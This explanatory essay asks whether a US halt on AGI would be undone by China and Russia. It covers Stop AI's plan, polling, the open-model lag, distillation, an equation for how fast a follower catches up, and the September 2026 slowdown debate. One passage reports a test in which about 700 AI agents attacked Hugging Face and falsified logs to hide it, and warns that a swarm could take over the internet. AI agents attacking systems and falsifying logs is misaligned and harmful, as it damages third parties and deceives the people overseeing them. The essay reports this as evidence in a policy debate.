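# Halting AGI across borders: whether US action can slow China and Russia, and what peaceful resistance there would require

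## The objection that rivals will carry on, and one campaign's answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in every field. Several companies, most of them American, are trying to build both. The most capable models at a given time, and the firms that build them, are called the frontier.

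Organised opposition to AGI development dates mostly from 2023. That March, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Street campaigns followed. Their members fear that people will lose control of a system more capable than they are, and many think human extinction is a real possibility.

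They want a halt, meaning a stop to the development of more capable general AI. A pause is a temporary halt. In a unilateral halt, one country stops regardless of what the others do. In a conditional halt, a country promises to stop if the others do, and carries on until then. In a mutual halt, the countries agree to stop together. Companies can make the same three choices. A unilateral halt exposes a country to any rival that openly carries on, while a mutual halt exposes it only to a rival that cheats.

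### The objection

American campaigners hear one reply more than any other, which is that China and Russia will go on. Set out in full, the argument has four claims:

1. A halt in the United States stops only US firms.
2. Developers in rival countries carry on.
3. They catch up with the United States and pass it.
4. The dangerous system gets built anyway, so the world is no safer, and the United States is weaker.

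President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* quotes the opening claim of the US government's AI Action Plan, that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. TIME reported that technology executives and lobbyists have repeatedly used the race argument against domestic regulation. In November 2026, Elliot Callender went on hunger strike outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, a frontier AI company, to protest recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Defenders of the practice make the same argument, that if one lab or one nation's labs gave it up, someone else would inevitably take it further, according to Tom's Hardware's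 *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

The hardest version to answer comes from Prasad and Welch's *AI Race*, which distinguishes definite races from indefinite ones. In a definite race, such as a marathon, only the order at the finishing line counts. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 was indefinite, because either side could always build more ships and each feared being behind at any moment. Prasad and Welch class AI as an indefinite race, so a brief Chinese lead would be enough for an American halt to do damage. They give two reasons. First, an economy with transformative AI might grow so much faster that the gap in output widens exponentially, and output has decided long wars. Second, Chinese leaders who had drawn level with the United States but did not expect to stay level might decide to move against Taiwan while they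 could. The historian Nick Mulder calls this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia", and one example is Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941.

This is a serious argument, but its two halves count against different policies. Now-or-never pressure falls on the side that expects to lose ground. A six-month American pause could give Beijing a closing window, but a permanent ban would not, since China could expect its advantage to grow and could wait. The worry about compounding growth is slight for a six-month pause and severe for a permanent ban. Prasad and Welch also write that the United States should keep ahead unless concerns about existential safety become overwhelming. Campaigners for a halt believe they already have, so much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AGI is.

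The claim that the world would be "no safer" also needs more support than it usually gets, because it conflates two dangers. One is a system that nobody can control. It hardly matters whose data centre such a system starts in, so delaying it by some years is useful even if China builds it in the end. The other danger is a rival government gaining a decisive advantage. In that case the delay is worth much less to Americans, and the halt itself may have caused the harm. People who press the objection tend to have the rival government in mind, while campaigners tend to be thinking of the uncontrollable system.

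### Stop AI's plan

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, they had wanted to take illegal direct action, which the older group PauseAI did not allow. Reichstadter said in the interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike* that Stop AI's founding principle is that superintelligence is too dangerous ever to build, whereas PauseAI holds that nobody should build it until they can do so safely.

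In a written proposal from 2025, Stop AI explains how it expects to win a permanent ban and what it would do about China and Russia. The first step is to bring 3.5 per cent of the US population, roughly 12 million people, into peaceful protest through civil disobedience and demonstrations. The figure comes from research on campaigns to overthrow governments. Stop AI first describes it as only an illustration of what peaceful protest can do, but in the next paragraph treats it as the threshold at which "we can stop AI development". The proposal also includes a second route that needs far fewer people, in which a small group repeatedly barricades the entrances of AI offices and data centres. Stop AI models this route on Just Stop Oil, a British group it credits with ending new oil and gas licences even though far less than 1 per cent of the population was behind it.

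Stop AI would start with the United States because, it argues, all the companies leading the race are there. It would turn to China and Russia only after winning in the United States. It expects people in both countries, like Americans, not to want to die because of AGI, live under an AI dictatorship or feel useless. If their governments do not listen to them, Stop AI would do everything in its power to help them resist peacefully. The group adds, "We should be prepared to die in that peaceful resistance." It says it is working to establish contacts in both countries and needs help doing so. No later statement from the group about those contacts has come to light.

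Stop AI accepts that rivals may carry on for a time and proposes to deal with that afterwards, through grassroots action. How long they would carry on depends on what the United States gives up. Stop AI wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It would start with any neural network whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, then lower the limit to 10¹², a ten-trillionth of that. The usual objection assumes that American firms would stop while ahead and that others would need months to catch up. But if the United States alone destroyed these models, it would have no lead, since Prasad and Welch already cited reports of a Chinese model better than GPT-4. Stop AI does not explain whether governments would wait for other countries before destroying their models.

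### Stop AI in 2026

The group that would have to carry out this plan is very small and has had a bad year. Morgan (2026) recounts in *Inside the AI resistance* that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. In November the group expelled Kirchner, who by Morgan's account had struck its new leader, Matthew Hall, and declared himself done with non-violence. Stop AI condemned him and warned the authorities and AI companies. Kirchner then disappeared. Under Hall, the group has broadened its message beyond extinction to surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, and members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion have been mentoring it.

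On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Somebody cut the chain, and the police cited the protesters, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). In June 2026 a jury convicted one of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, rejecting her defence that the danger from AI made the blockade necessary. She served seven days in August. About 20 people came to the press conference before the trial, where Reichstadter spoke again, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) described the group as struggling to gain traction. About 20 came again after the sentence. Kaufmyn said then that Stop AI was shifting its attention from company executives to the legislators in San Francisco's City Hall, according to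 Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026).

The group's aim has stayed international. In January 2026 its social media profile called for a "permanent global ban" on superintelligence, and Kaufmyn, before going to jail, asked for a global ban on the race to build it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). A global ban is the goal, and the 2025 proposal remains the group's account of how China and Russia would join it.

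Other campaigns draw more people, though nowhere near 12 million. A march in San Francisco in July 2026 drew a crowd in the low hundreds, Sloan estimates in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). On 20 October the non-profit Irreplaceable organised walkouts across 50 US cities and college campuses, and about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026).

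### Does anyone want a unilateral halt?

Most campaigners say the objection does not apply to them. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and its *FAQ* adds that China has to sign it too. The group thinks China might well agree. It argues that a government so intent on control has more reason than most to fear an uncontrollable technology, and notes that China was the only country to raise the possibility of a pause when the UN Security Council discussed AI safety.

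Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* has a supporter of a pause repeatedly propose a bilateral, verifiable agreement, while an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would hand the world to China. The supporter protests that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause and quotes PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher David Krueger as evidence. Yudkowsky's stated goal is for enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop that no country loses by stopping. Krueger wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China to do the same, and then everyone. The supporter ends by challenging anyone who thinks somebody is demanding a unilateral pause to name that person.

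Stop AI is a fair candidate. Its final aim is global, but its plan doesn't make an American stop conditional on a Chinese one. Some protests aimed at single companies also demand a stop without waiting for rivals. When Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, he wanted the company to stop at once and then use its resources to end the global race through negotiation, as The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported. Callender asked for much the same in 2026.

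Others have made their demands conditional. According to Dazed (2025), Michaël Trazzi, who joined the 2025 hunger strike from outside Google DeepMind in London, asked only that DeepMind say it was willing to halt if all the other major companies in the West and China did. The marchers of July 2026 put the same demand to the head of every major lab. The Anthropic Institute has come close to agreeing. In a statement that Sloan quotes, it says it expects the company would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, once systems exist to check. Such a promise avoids the objection because it requires nothing of a company until its rivals act, but for the same reason it can't halt development by itself.

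The opponent in the dialogue does have a point, however. American protesters can pressure American companies and politicians, but hardly anyone else. If Washington acts and the treaty never comes, the result is a unilateral halt, regardless of what the protesters asked for. PauseAI itself warns that a pause can backfire if governments carry it out badly.

### What Americans tell pollsters

As evidence that Americans would accept the risk, Stop AI cites a September 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute. In it, 67 per cent of respondents agreed that the country should restrict how powerful models can become, even if American companies might fall behind China.

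The closest recent match is Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), an April survey in which a majority of voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. The objection does change some minds. When America's New Majority Project asked voters to consider the threat of Chinese leadership in AI, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 per cent, but 50 per cent still preferred limits.

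Newer surveys still find that Americans prefer caution, but also show the limits of that preference. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, October 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent thought the pace too fast and 8 per cent too slow. Slightly fewer than half said competing with China was very or extremely important for the government, against about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. But in a survey of 2,051 adults a month earlier, most said that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Many Americans evidently want both to slow down and to stay ahead of China. That is good news for a campaign for limits or a treaty, but much less so for a group that wants to destroy every model since GPT-4. Expressing concern about AI to a pollster is also a long way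 from sitting down to block a door.

### What the plan depends on

Stop AI's plan makes several unproven assumptions. It assumes that twelve million protesters would be enough to change a policy, which is different from bringing down a government. It also assumes that an American halt would leave time to act abroad before Chinese developers reached AGI. How much time depends on how far behind they are and how much of their progress they owe to American models and chips. Russia matters to the plan only if it has a programme capable of reaching AGI. Beijing might also halt in response, which would make an uprising unnecessary, but each side would need some way to detect cheating by the other. Otherwise, the plan depends on whether Chinese and Russian citizens share the fear of AGI, whether they can organise against their governments' AI programmes without going to prison, and whether foreigners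 can help them without making their position worse.

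## How long a halted United States would stay ahead of China

If American developers stopped tomorrow, how soon a Chinese company caught up would depend on how far behind it is now and how fast it could move without a leader to learn from. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers only the current gap. He writes that democracies can slow down by no more than the lead their companies hold, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian quotes that passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies on offer implied that a larger lead is always better.

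The catch-up time, meaning the months a follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped, can be longer than the follower's lag. A follower that has been learning from the leader slows down as it runs out of things to learn, and how much longer it takes to catch up depends on how much it was learning.

### The gap in late 2026

Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, with closed models, which companies run on their own servers. This is a fair stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because the best closed models are American and, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*), the largest and best open-weight models are nearly all Chinese.

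On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, so an American model is not necessarily close to the frontier. Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. On its general index, which combines many tests, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May.

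*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on the institute's own cybersecurity tests. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months based on the length of task a model can finish half the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Mozilla also calculated that this task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, the gap would soon close, but such short trends are unreliable.

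Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Developers can train for public benchmarks, and the questions can accidentally leak into training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones and finds open models four to six months behind on the public set but eight to ten behind on the private set. Even public tests can rank the same model very differently. @IT reports that RedMonk had Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 third on a well-known coding test and tenth on an index closer to ordinary office work. Tests also become outdated, because a benchmark that separates models one year is too easy the next, and scores bunch near the top. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore scores each generation on tests from its own time. By that method, open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 and GPT-4o in December 2024.

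The date also matters, because the gap changes abruptly with every release. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index when it came out on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Three leading American models had 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, was ahead. That one model kept China behind, and it is the only one a rival has to match to catch up.

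None of these figures includes models that American companies use internally but haven't released, so the true lead may be longer. But Chinese companies often sell access to a model before they publish its weights (Moonshot promised the weights of K3.1 Pro for early November), so counting from the download date overstates their lag. A lag of three to seven months is a reasonable estimate, though the private benchmarks are a reason to suspect it could be longer.

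### What Chinese developers take from American work

Diffusion is the spread of methods and knowledge from the leading developers to those behind them. Researchers publish papers, talk at conferences and take what they know to new employers, sometimes in other countries. Competitors also learn from a product launch that an approach works and is worth paying for, even if the company explains nothing. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that startled American investors in January 2025, followed such a launch. OpenAI had shown that a model could do much better by reasoning at length before it answered, and DeepSeek released its own version faster than many American companies did, according to Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects.

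Chinese companies can also learn from American open-weight models, although less than they used to. Meta used to publish the weights of its Llama models, which anyone could study or build on, but has since moved to a closed model called Muse Spark. RedMonk found only a few American models among the strongest open-weight ones, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. American companies now probably learn more from Chinese weights than Chinese companies learn from American ones.

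The channel that US officials worry about is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights or training data, only an account, or thousands of accounts if the model's owner is trying to block it. Distillation can bring a model most of the way to the stronger model's level for far less money than the stronger model took to develop, but it is much less useful for going beyond that level.

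In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Industry objected to the ban, and by the end of that week 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restricting open models, @IT reports. Developers who complain of distillation have mostly accused rivals of breaking terms of service, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights.

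On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Distillation is a standard technique, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as such in July.

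Lambert's account of Kimi K3 favours the second view. He contrasts the model with R1 and credits Moonshot with steadily scaling up known ingredients, including data, algorithms, architecture and tools, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. That doesn't rule out heavy distillation, since some of the data could have come from American models, and nobody outside the companies can say how much did.

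How long the United States would stay ahead after a halt depends heavily on how much of China's progress is borrowed from American work. If most of it is, Chinese progress should slow once Americans stop producing anything new to borrow. If Chinese developers would have made the same advances on their own, a halt gives them time to catch up.

### An equation for catching up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, begins by calculating how long a leader that halts alone would stay ahead, though most of the paper concerns how long a joint pause could hold. It measures capability on an index where 0 means AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 means it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a leader at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, with progress accelerating as AI helps to build its successors. The follower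 starts six months behind, at −0.0585.

Equation 7 of the paper gives the follower's speed. With Gan's settings for growth filled in, it comes to this:

speed of B = a × 2^(t/12) × 10^B + δ × (A − B)

A is the leader's capability, B is the follower's, and t is the number of months since the halt. The first part is the follower's own research. Its base speed, a, doubles every year as the follower's compute (chips, data centres and electricity) grows, and the research also speeds up as B rises, because better models help with it. The second part is diffusion, which closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. Gan sets a at 0.001616 and δ at 0.1063.

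Suppose the leader halts at 0. In that month, the follower's own research adds about 0.0014 to its index value (0.001616 × 10^(−0.0585)), and diffusion adds about 0.0062 (0.1063 × 0.0585). Diffusion therefore supplies 81 per cent of the total gain of 0.0076.

Diffusion then slows. When the equation is solved month by month, the gap falls to 0.0229 after half a year, so the follower has covered about three fifths of the distance. Diffusion supplies only 53 per cent of the follower's progress by then, and 29 per cent after nine months. The follower's own research grows over this period, but not enough to offset the decline in diffusion. The follower draws level after 12 months, twice its original lag.

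Gan's 12 months is an assumption, not a finding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had proposed a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 as judgements, and Gan looked for values of a and δ that would meet two conditions. At the halt, the follower has to be moving as fast as the leader was six months earlier, when the leader was at the same level. After the halt, it has to need 12 months to catch up. If the follower had been keeping pace entirely through its own research, it would retrace the leader's path and catch up in six months. For it to take 12, 81 per cent of its speed must have come from a source that runs out after the halt.

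A simpler calculation, which holds the follower's own speed constant, shows how sensitive diffusion's share of progress is to the assumed lag. If u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the halt, the catch-up time divided by the lag is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u. For catch-up to take twice as long as the lag, u has to be about 3.9, which makes diffusion 80 per cent of progress. Had Gan kept the 12-month catch-up but chosen a lag of four months, diffusion's share would have been 94 per cent, and with a lag of eight months, 58 per cent.

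### What happens when the assumptions change

The table below gives the catch-up time for a range of cases. Some are in the paper, and the others come from solving the same equation with different inputs.

| Case | Months to catch a halted leader | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, diffusion 81 per cent of progress | 12.0 | Gan's baseline |
| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 | Gan |
| Diffusion stops completely at the halt | 20.3 | Solved from equation 7 |
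| Diffusion rate doubles at the halt | 8.9 | Solved from equation 7 |
| Three months behind, all else unchanged | 9.0 | Solved from equation 7 |
| Three months behind but keeping pace, diffusion 81 per cent | 6.1 | Solved from equation 7 |
| Six months behind and keeping pace, diffusion 41 per cent | 7.6 | Gan |
| Six months behind and keeping pace, no diffusion | 6.0 | Gan |
| Six months behind, same compute as the leader, no diffusion | 4.4 | Gan |

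Two of these rows assume the same six-month lag and no diffusion after the halt, but the United States stays ahead for 20 months in one and six months in the other. In the 20-month case, the follower had depended on American work, and American secrets become perfectly secure when the halt begins, so it is left with its own rather weak research. In the six-month case, the follower never needed American work. Before the halt, benchmarks would show the same gap in both cases.

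So cutting diffusion would help a halting country, but discovering that there was little diffusion to begin with would be bad news. People who play down distillation to defend Chinese engineers are, in effect, arguing that a unilateral halt would buy less time.

Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests using a three-month lag, which gives a catch-up time of about nine months if nothing else in the equation changes. But a follower with those settings would be moving at only about half the speed the leader had three months before, so it would have been falling further behind and wouldn't have stayed at three months for long. If it was instead holding steady at three months, with the same 81 per cent of its progress coming from diffusion, it would catch up in about six months. A steady lag seems to fit Epoch AI's estimates better, which put the gap at around three months in October 2025 and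 four in the first half of 2026.

In the bottom row, the follower has as much compute as the leader, and there is no diffusion. It draws level in 4.4 months, less than its lag, because it can repeat the leader's last six months of work with the larger stock of chips that exists by then. US chip controls target compute, and Gan's result shows why they matter to this argument and why a halt that released American chips onto the world market would be self-defeating.

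The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a global halt, is less optimistic than Gan's baseline. In its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that an American pause alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. This equals the existing lag, as the equation predicts for a follower that keeps pace through its own research. They think a deal between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. They use the short estimate to argue for a treaty.

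Gan's baseline implies that, at the same level of capability and on the same date, the follower's own research would run at 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Because the model has steeply diminishing returns to compute, the leader could match that pace with 1.7 per cent of its chips. This looks low for companies that have produced something like Kimi K3, even with help. If the follower's pace is raised from 13 to 27 per cent of the leader's, and diffusion is adjusted so that the follower still keeps up, the estimate falls from 12 months to about nine. At 42 per cent it falls to 7.6. With a lag of three to seven months, five to ten months seems more plausible than a year, and 20 months would require more secrecy than American companies have ever achieved.

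### What a halt would do to diffusion

Gan holds δ fixed, but a halt would change it, and probably in more than one way.

Some of the flow would decline faster than the equation implies. Followers would have no new American product launches to imitate, and the government might require companies to withdraw their best models from sale, which would end distillation from them. However, a follower that expected the withdrawal would collect as many outputs as it could beforehand.

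Researchers moving abroad are the larger worry. A halt in the United States would put thousands of the world's best-informed AI researchers out of work, or at least out of the work they want to do. Some would go into safety research or leave the field, but others would take jobs abroad and bring the unpublished knowledge that had kept their old employers ahead. If that doubled the rate of diffusion, the catch-up time in Gan's baseline would fall from 12 months to just under nine. It could fall further, because experienced staff would also improve the follower's own research, the part of its progress that doesn't fade.

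Firms can move too. Most countries would welcome a frontier laboratory, and a company that could take its staff and weights to one of them would not have halted. A leak or theft of weights would also undermine a halt, since it would reduce the gap in the equation to zero overnight and make estimates of diffusion irrelevant. A serious unilateral halt would therefore need guards on the weights, limits on chip exports, and some way to deal with emigration, which is hard to prevent in a free country. Destroying the weights, as Stop AI proposes, would prevent their theft but would also give up the lead.

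Even if China overtakes the United States, a halt can still delay the date at which anybody builds an uncontrollable system. We can estimate the delay by extending the equation past the point where China takes the lead. In Gan's baseline, if the United States stopped permanently, China would reach the top of the index 48 months after the halt, whereas the United States would have got there in 18 months if it had kept racing. The halt would therefore delay the most dangerous systems by two and a half years, even if China never paused, because once ahead China would have nobody to learn from and would have to rely on its own slow research.

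That result is much better than "someone else will build it anyway" implies, but it depends heavily on Chinese research being weak. A follower that had been keeping pace unaided would reach the top in 24 months, a delay of only six months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would take a little under 20 months, so the halt would achieve almost nothing.

### Slowing down without stopping

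A government might prefer to slow its companies while keeping them ahead. In Gan's baseline, a leader at full speed uses half its compute to make models more capable. It could cut that share to about 0.86 per cent of its compute and never lose the lead, because the follower's unaided research is so slow. Below that level, the leader risks being overtaken. If it uses 0.5 per cent of its compute for capability research and a quarter for safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

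Staying ahead is a minimal goal, though. Gan also estimates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance for a leader that develops at full speed with no rival. This figure again comes from the AI Futures Project, and many researchers would consider it far too high. The differences between policies are more informative than the levels. If both countries race, the estimated chance is 80 per cent.

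Two safety rules increase the global risk when a rival is racing the leader. A ceiling on monthly risk, under which a company slows down whenever the danger in a given month would exceed a set limit, raises the global risk from 80 per cent to 97. A rule that researchers may only use AI models from some months earlier to help them build new ones raises it to 87 per cent. Without a rival, both rules help, lowering the leader's risk from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 respectively.

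This happens because both rules slow the leader most near the end, when models are most capable and most dangerous. The leader stays at that level while the follower, which obeys no such rule, catches up. There are then two very dangerous programmes instead of one, and the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Its contribution to global risk rises from 13 percentage points in a plain race to 47 under the ceiling.

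Slowing down early does much better. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed compute spent on safety research, lowers the global risk to 29 per cent. If the company spends the same pause serving customers, the risk is 71 per cent and the lead is gone. With a steady policy of 5 per cent on capability research and 25 per cent on safety, the risk is 41 per cent.

These comparisons all assume that the first country to reach the top of the index ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening against it. Gan states this assumption and also reports the results without it. If both countries continue until both reach the top, the risk is 99 per cent in the plain race, 99 per cent with the ceiling, and 97 per cent with the rule about older models. The two rules no longer add to the risk, but they barely reduce it. The risk from the early pause rises most, from 29 per cent to 94. An American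 pause followed by an American restart is therefore worth a great deal only if the United States wins and then can and will stop China, which is an alarming thing to depend on.

One of Gan's cases comes close to a permanent halt. The leader cuts capability research to 0.85 per cent of its compute, puts a quarter into safety, and stays just ahead of the follower for nearly four years. The global risk is 67 per cent whether or not the winner intervenes, and almost all of it comes from the follower. Even in a scenario where China never slows down, American restraint lowers the risk from 80 per cent to 67, or from 99 if nobody intervenes, largely because the follower has more time to learn how to make its systems safe. That time would be much shorter if the Chinese programme were stronger.

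## The September 2026 call to slow down and Beijing's answer

In Gan's model, China keeps developing AI whatever the United States does. Whether it actually would depends on its government's decisions, which a mathematical model can't determine. The closest thing to a test came in September 2026, when the heads of several leading American AI companies called for a slowdown and both governments had to respond.

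### What Amodei proposed

Support for a slowdown had been growing all summer. In June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Clark told CNN it was like being in a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). In late July, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

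On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was that during a test, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part, and they falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

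He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
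3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Campaigners for a halt can quote Amodei's reasons for slowing down, but he proposed much less than a halt. He wrote that pacing doesn't mean stopping the training of models, and he hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research. He still thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

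Amodei said a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, so he wanted restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) quotes him as expecting such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He has reasoned this way for years. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, and that the more it accelerates, the less time it has to be careful. Under his plan, American companies can slow down without being overtaken because export controls slow China down too.

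Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit outside evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, and that Musk named no policy. No one had defined a slowdown either, and *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists the open questions, such as whether a limit should apply to what models can do or to how companies divide their compute. Leicht adds that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer stayed out.

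### Trump's refusal

President Trump answered the next day in Doonbeg, Ireland. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. He also blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

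Trump's opposition matters even to a voluntary slowdown, because competitors who agree to limit what they develop may be breaking antitrust law. Leicht notes that some people think the president could use that law to stop them. Leicht also thinks Congress is unlikely to act in time. Some members want to go much further than Amodei. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

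The administration moved partway toward the companies' position on inspection. By November there was a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei said advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but he still had to propose legislation to set speed limits.

### Beijing's refusal

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

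Guo gave a fuller answer on Tuesday, when a journalist asked how China assessed the risks. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports him as saying that the speed of AI's development made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly, so that AI doesn't get out of control. He said that no single country or company could find the solution, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He also pointed to the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which updates China's classification of AI risks and recommends technical and regulatory measures against them. Chinese authorities had released it on Monday, the same day Beijing rejected a slowdown. China's official position gives development and security equal weight, which leaves no obvious reason to give up one for the other.

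The state-backed Global Times was blunter, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. It quoted technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while seeking a wider lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University attributed Amodei's stance to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models.

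The newspaper has an obvious interest in this reading, but on containment it was largely describing what Amodei had written. The contradiction Xiang sees is weaker than it looks, because governments often put pressure on a rival while offering it a deal. Falcucci reports in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that Amodei himself mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. But the two superpowers had roughly comparable arsenals, and neither had to accept that the other would pull further ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

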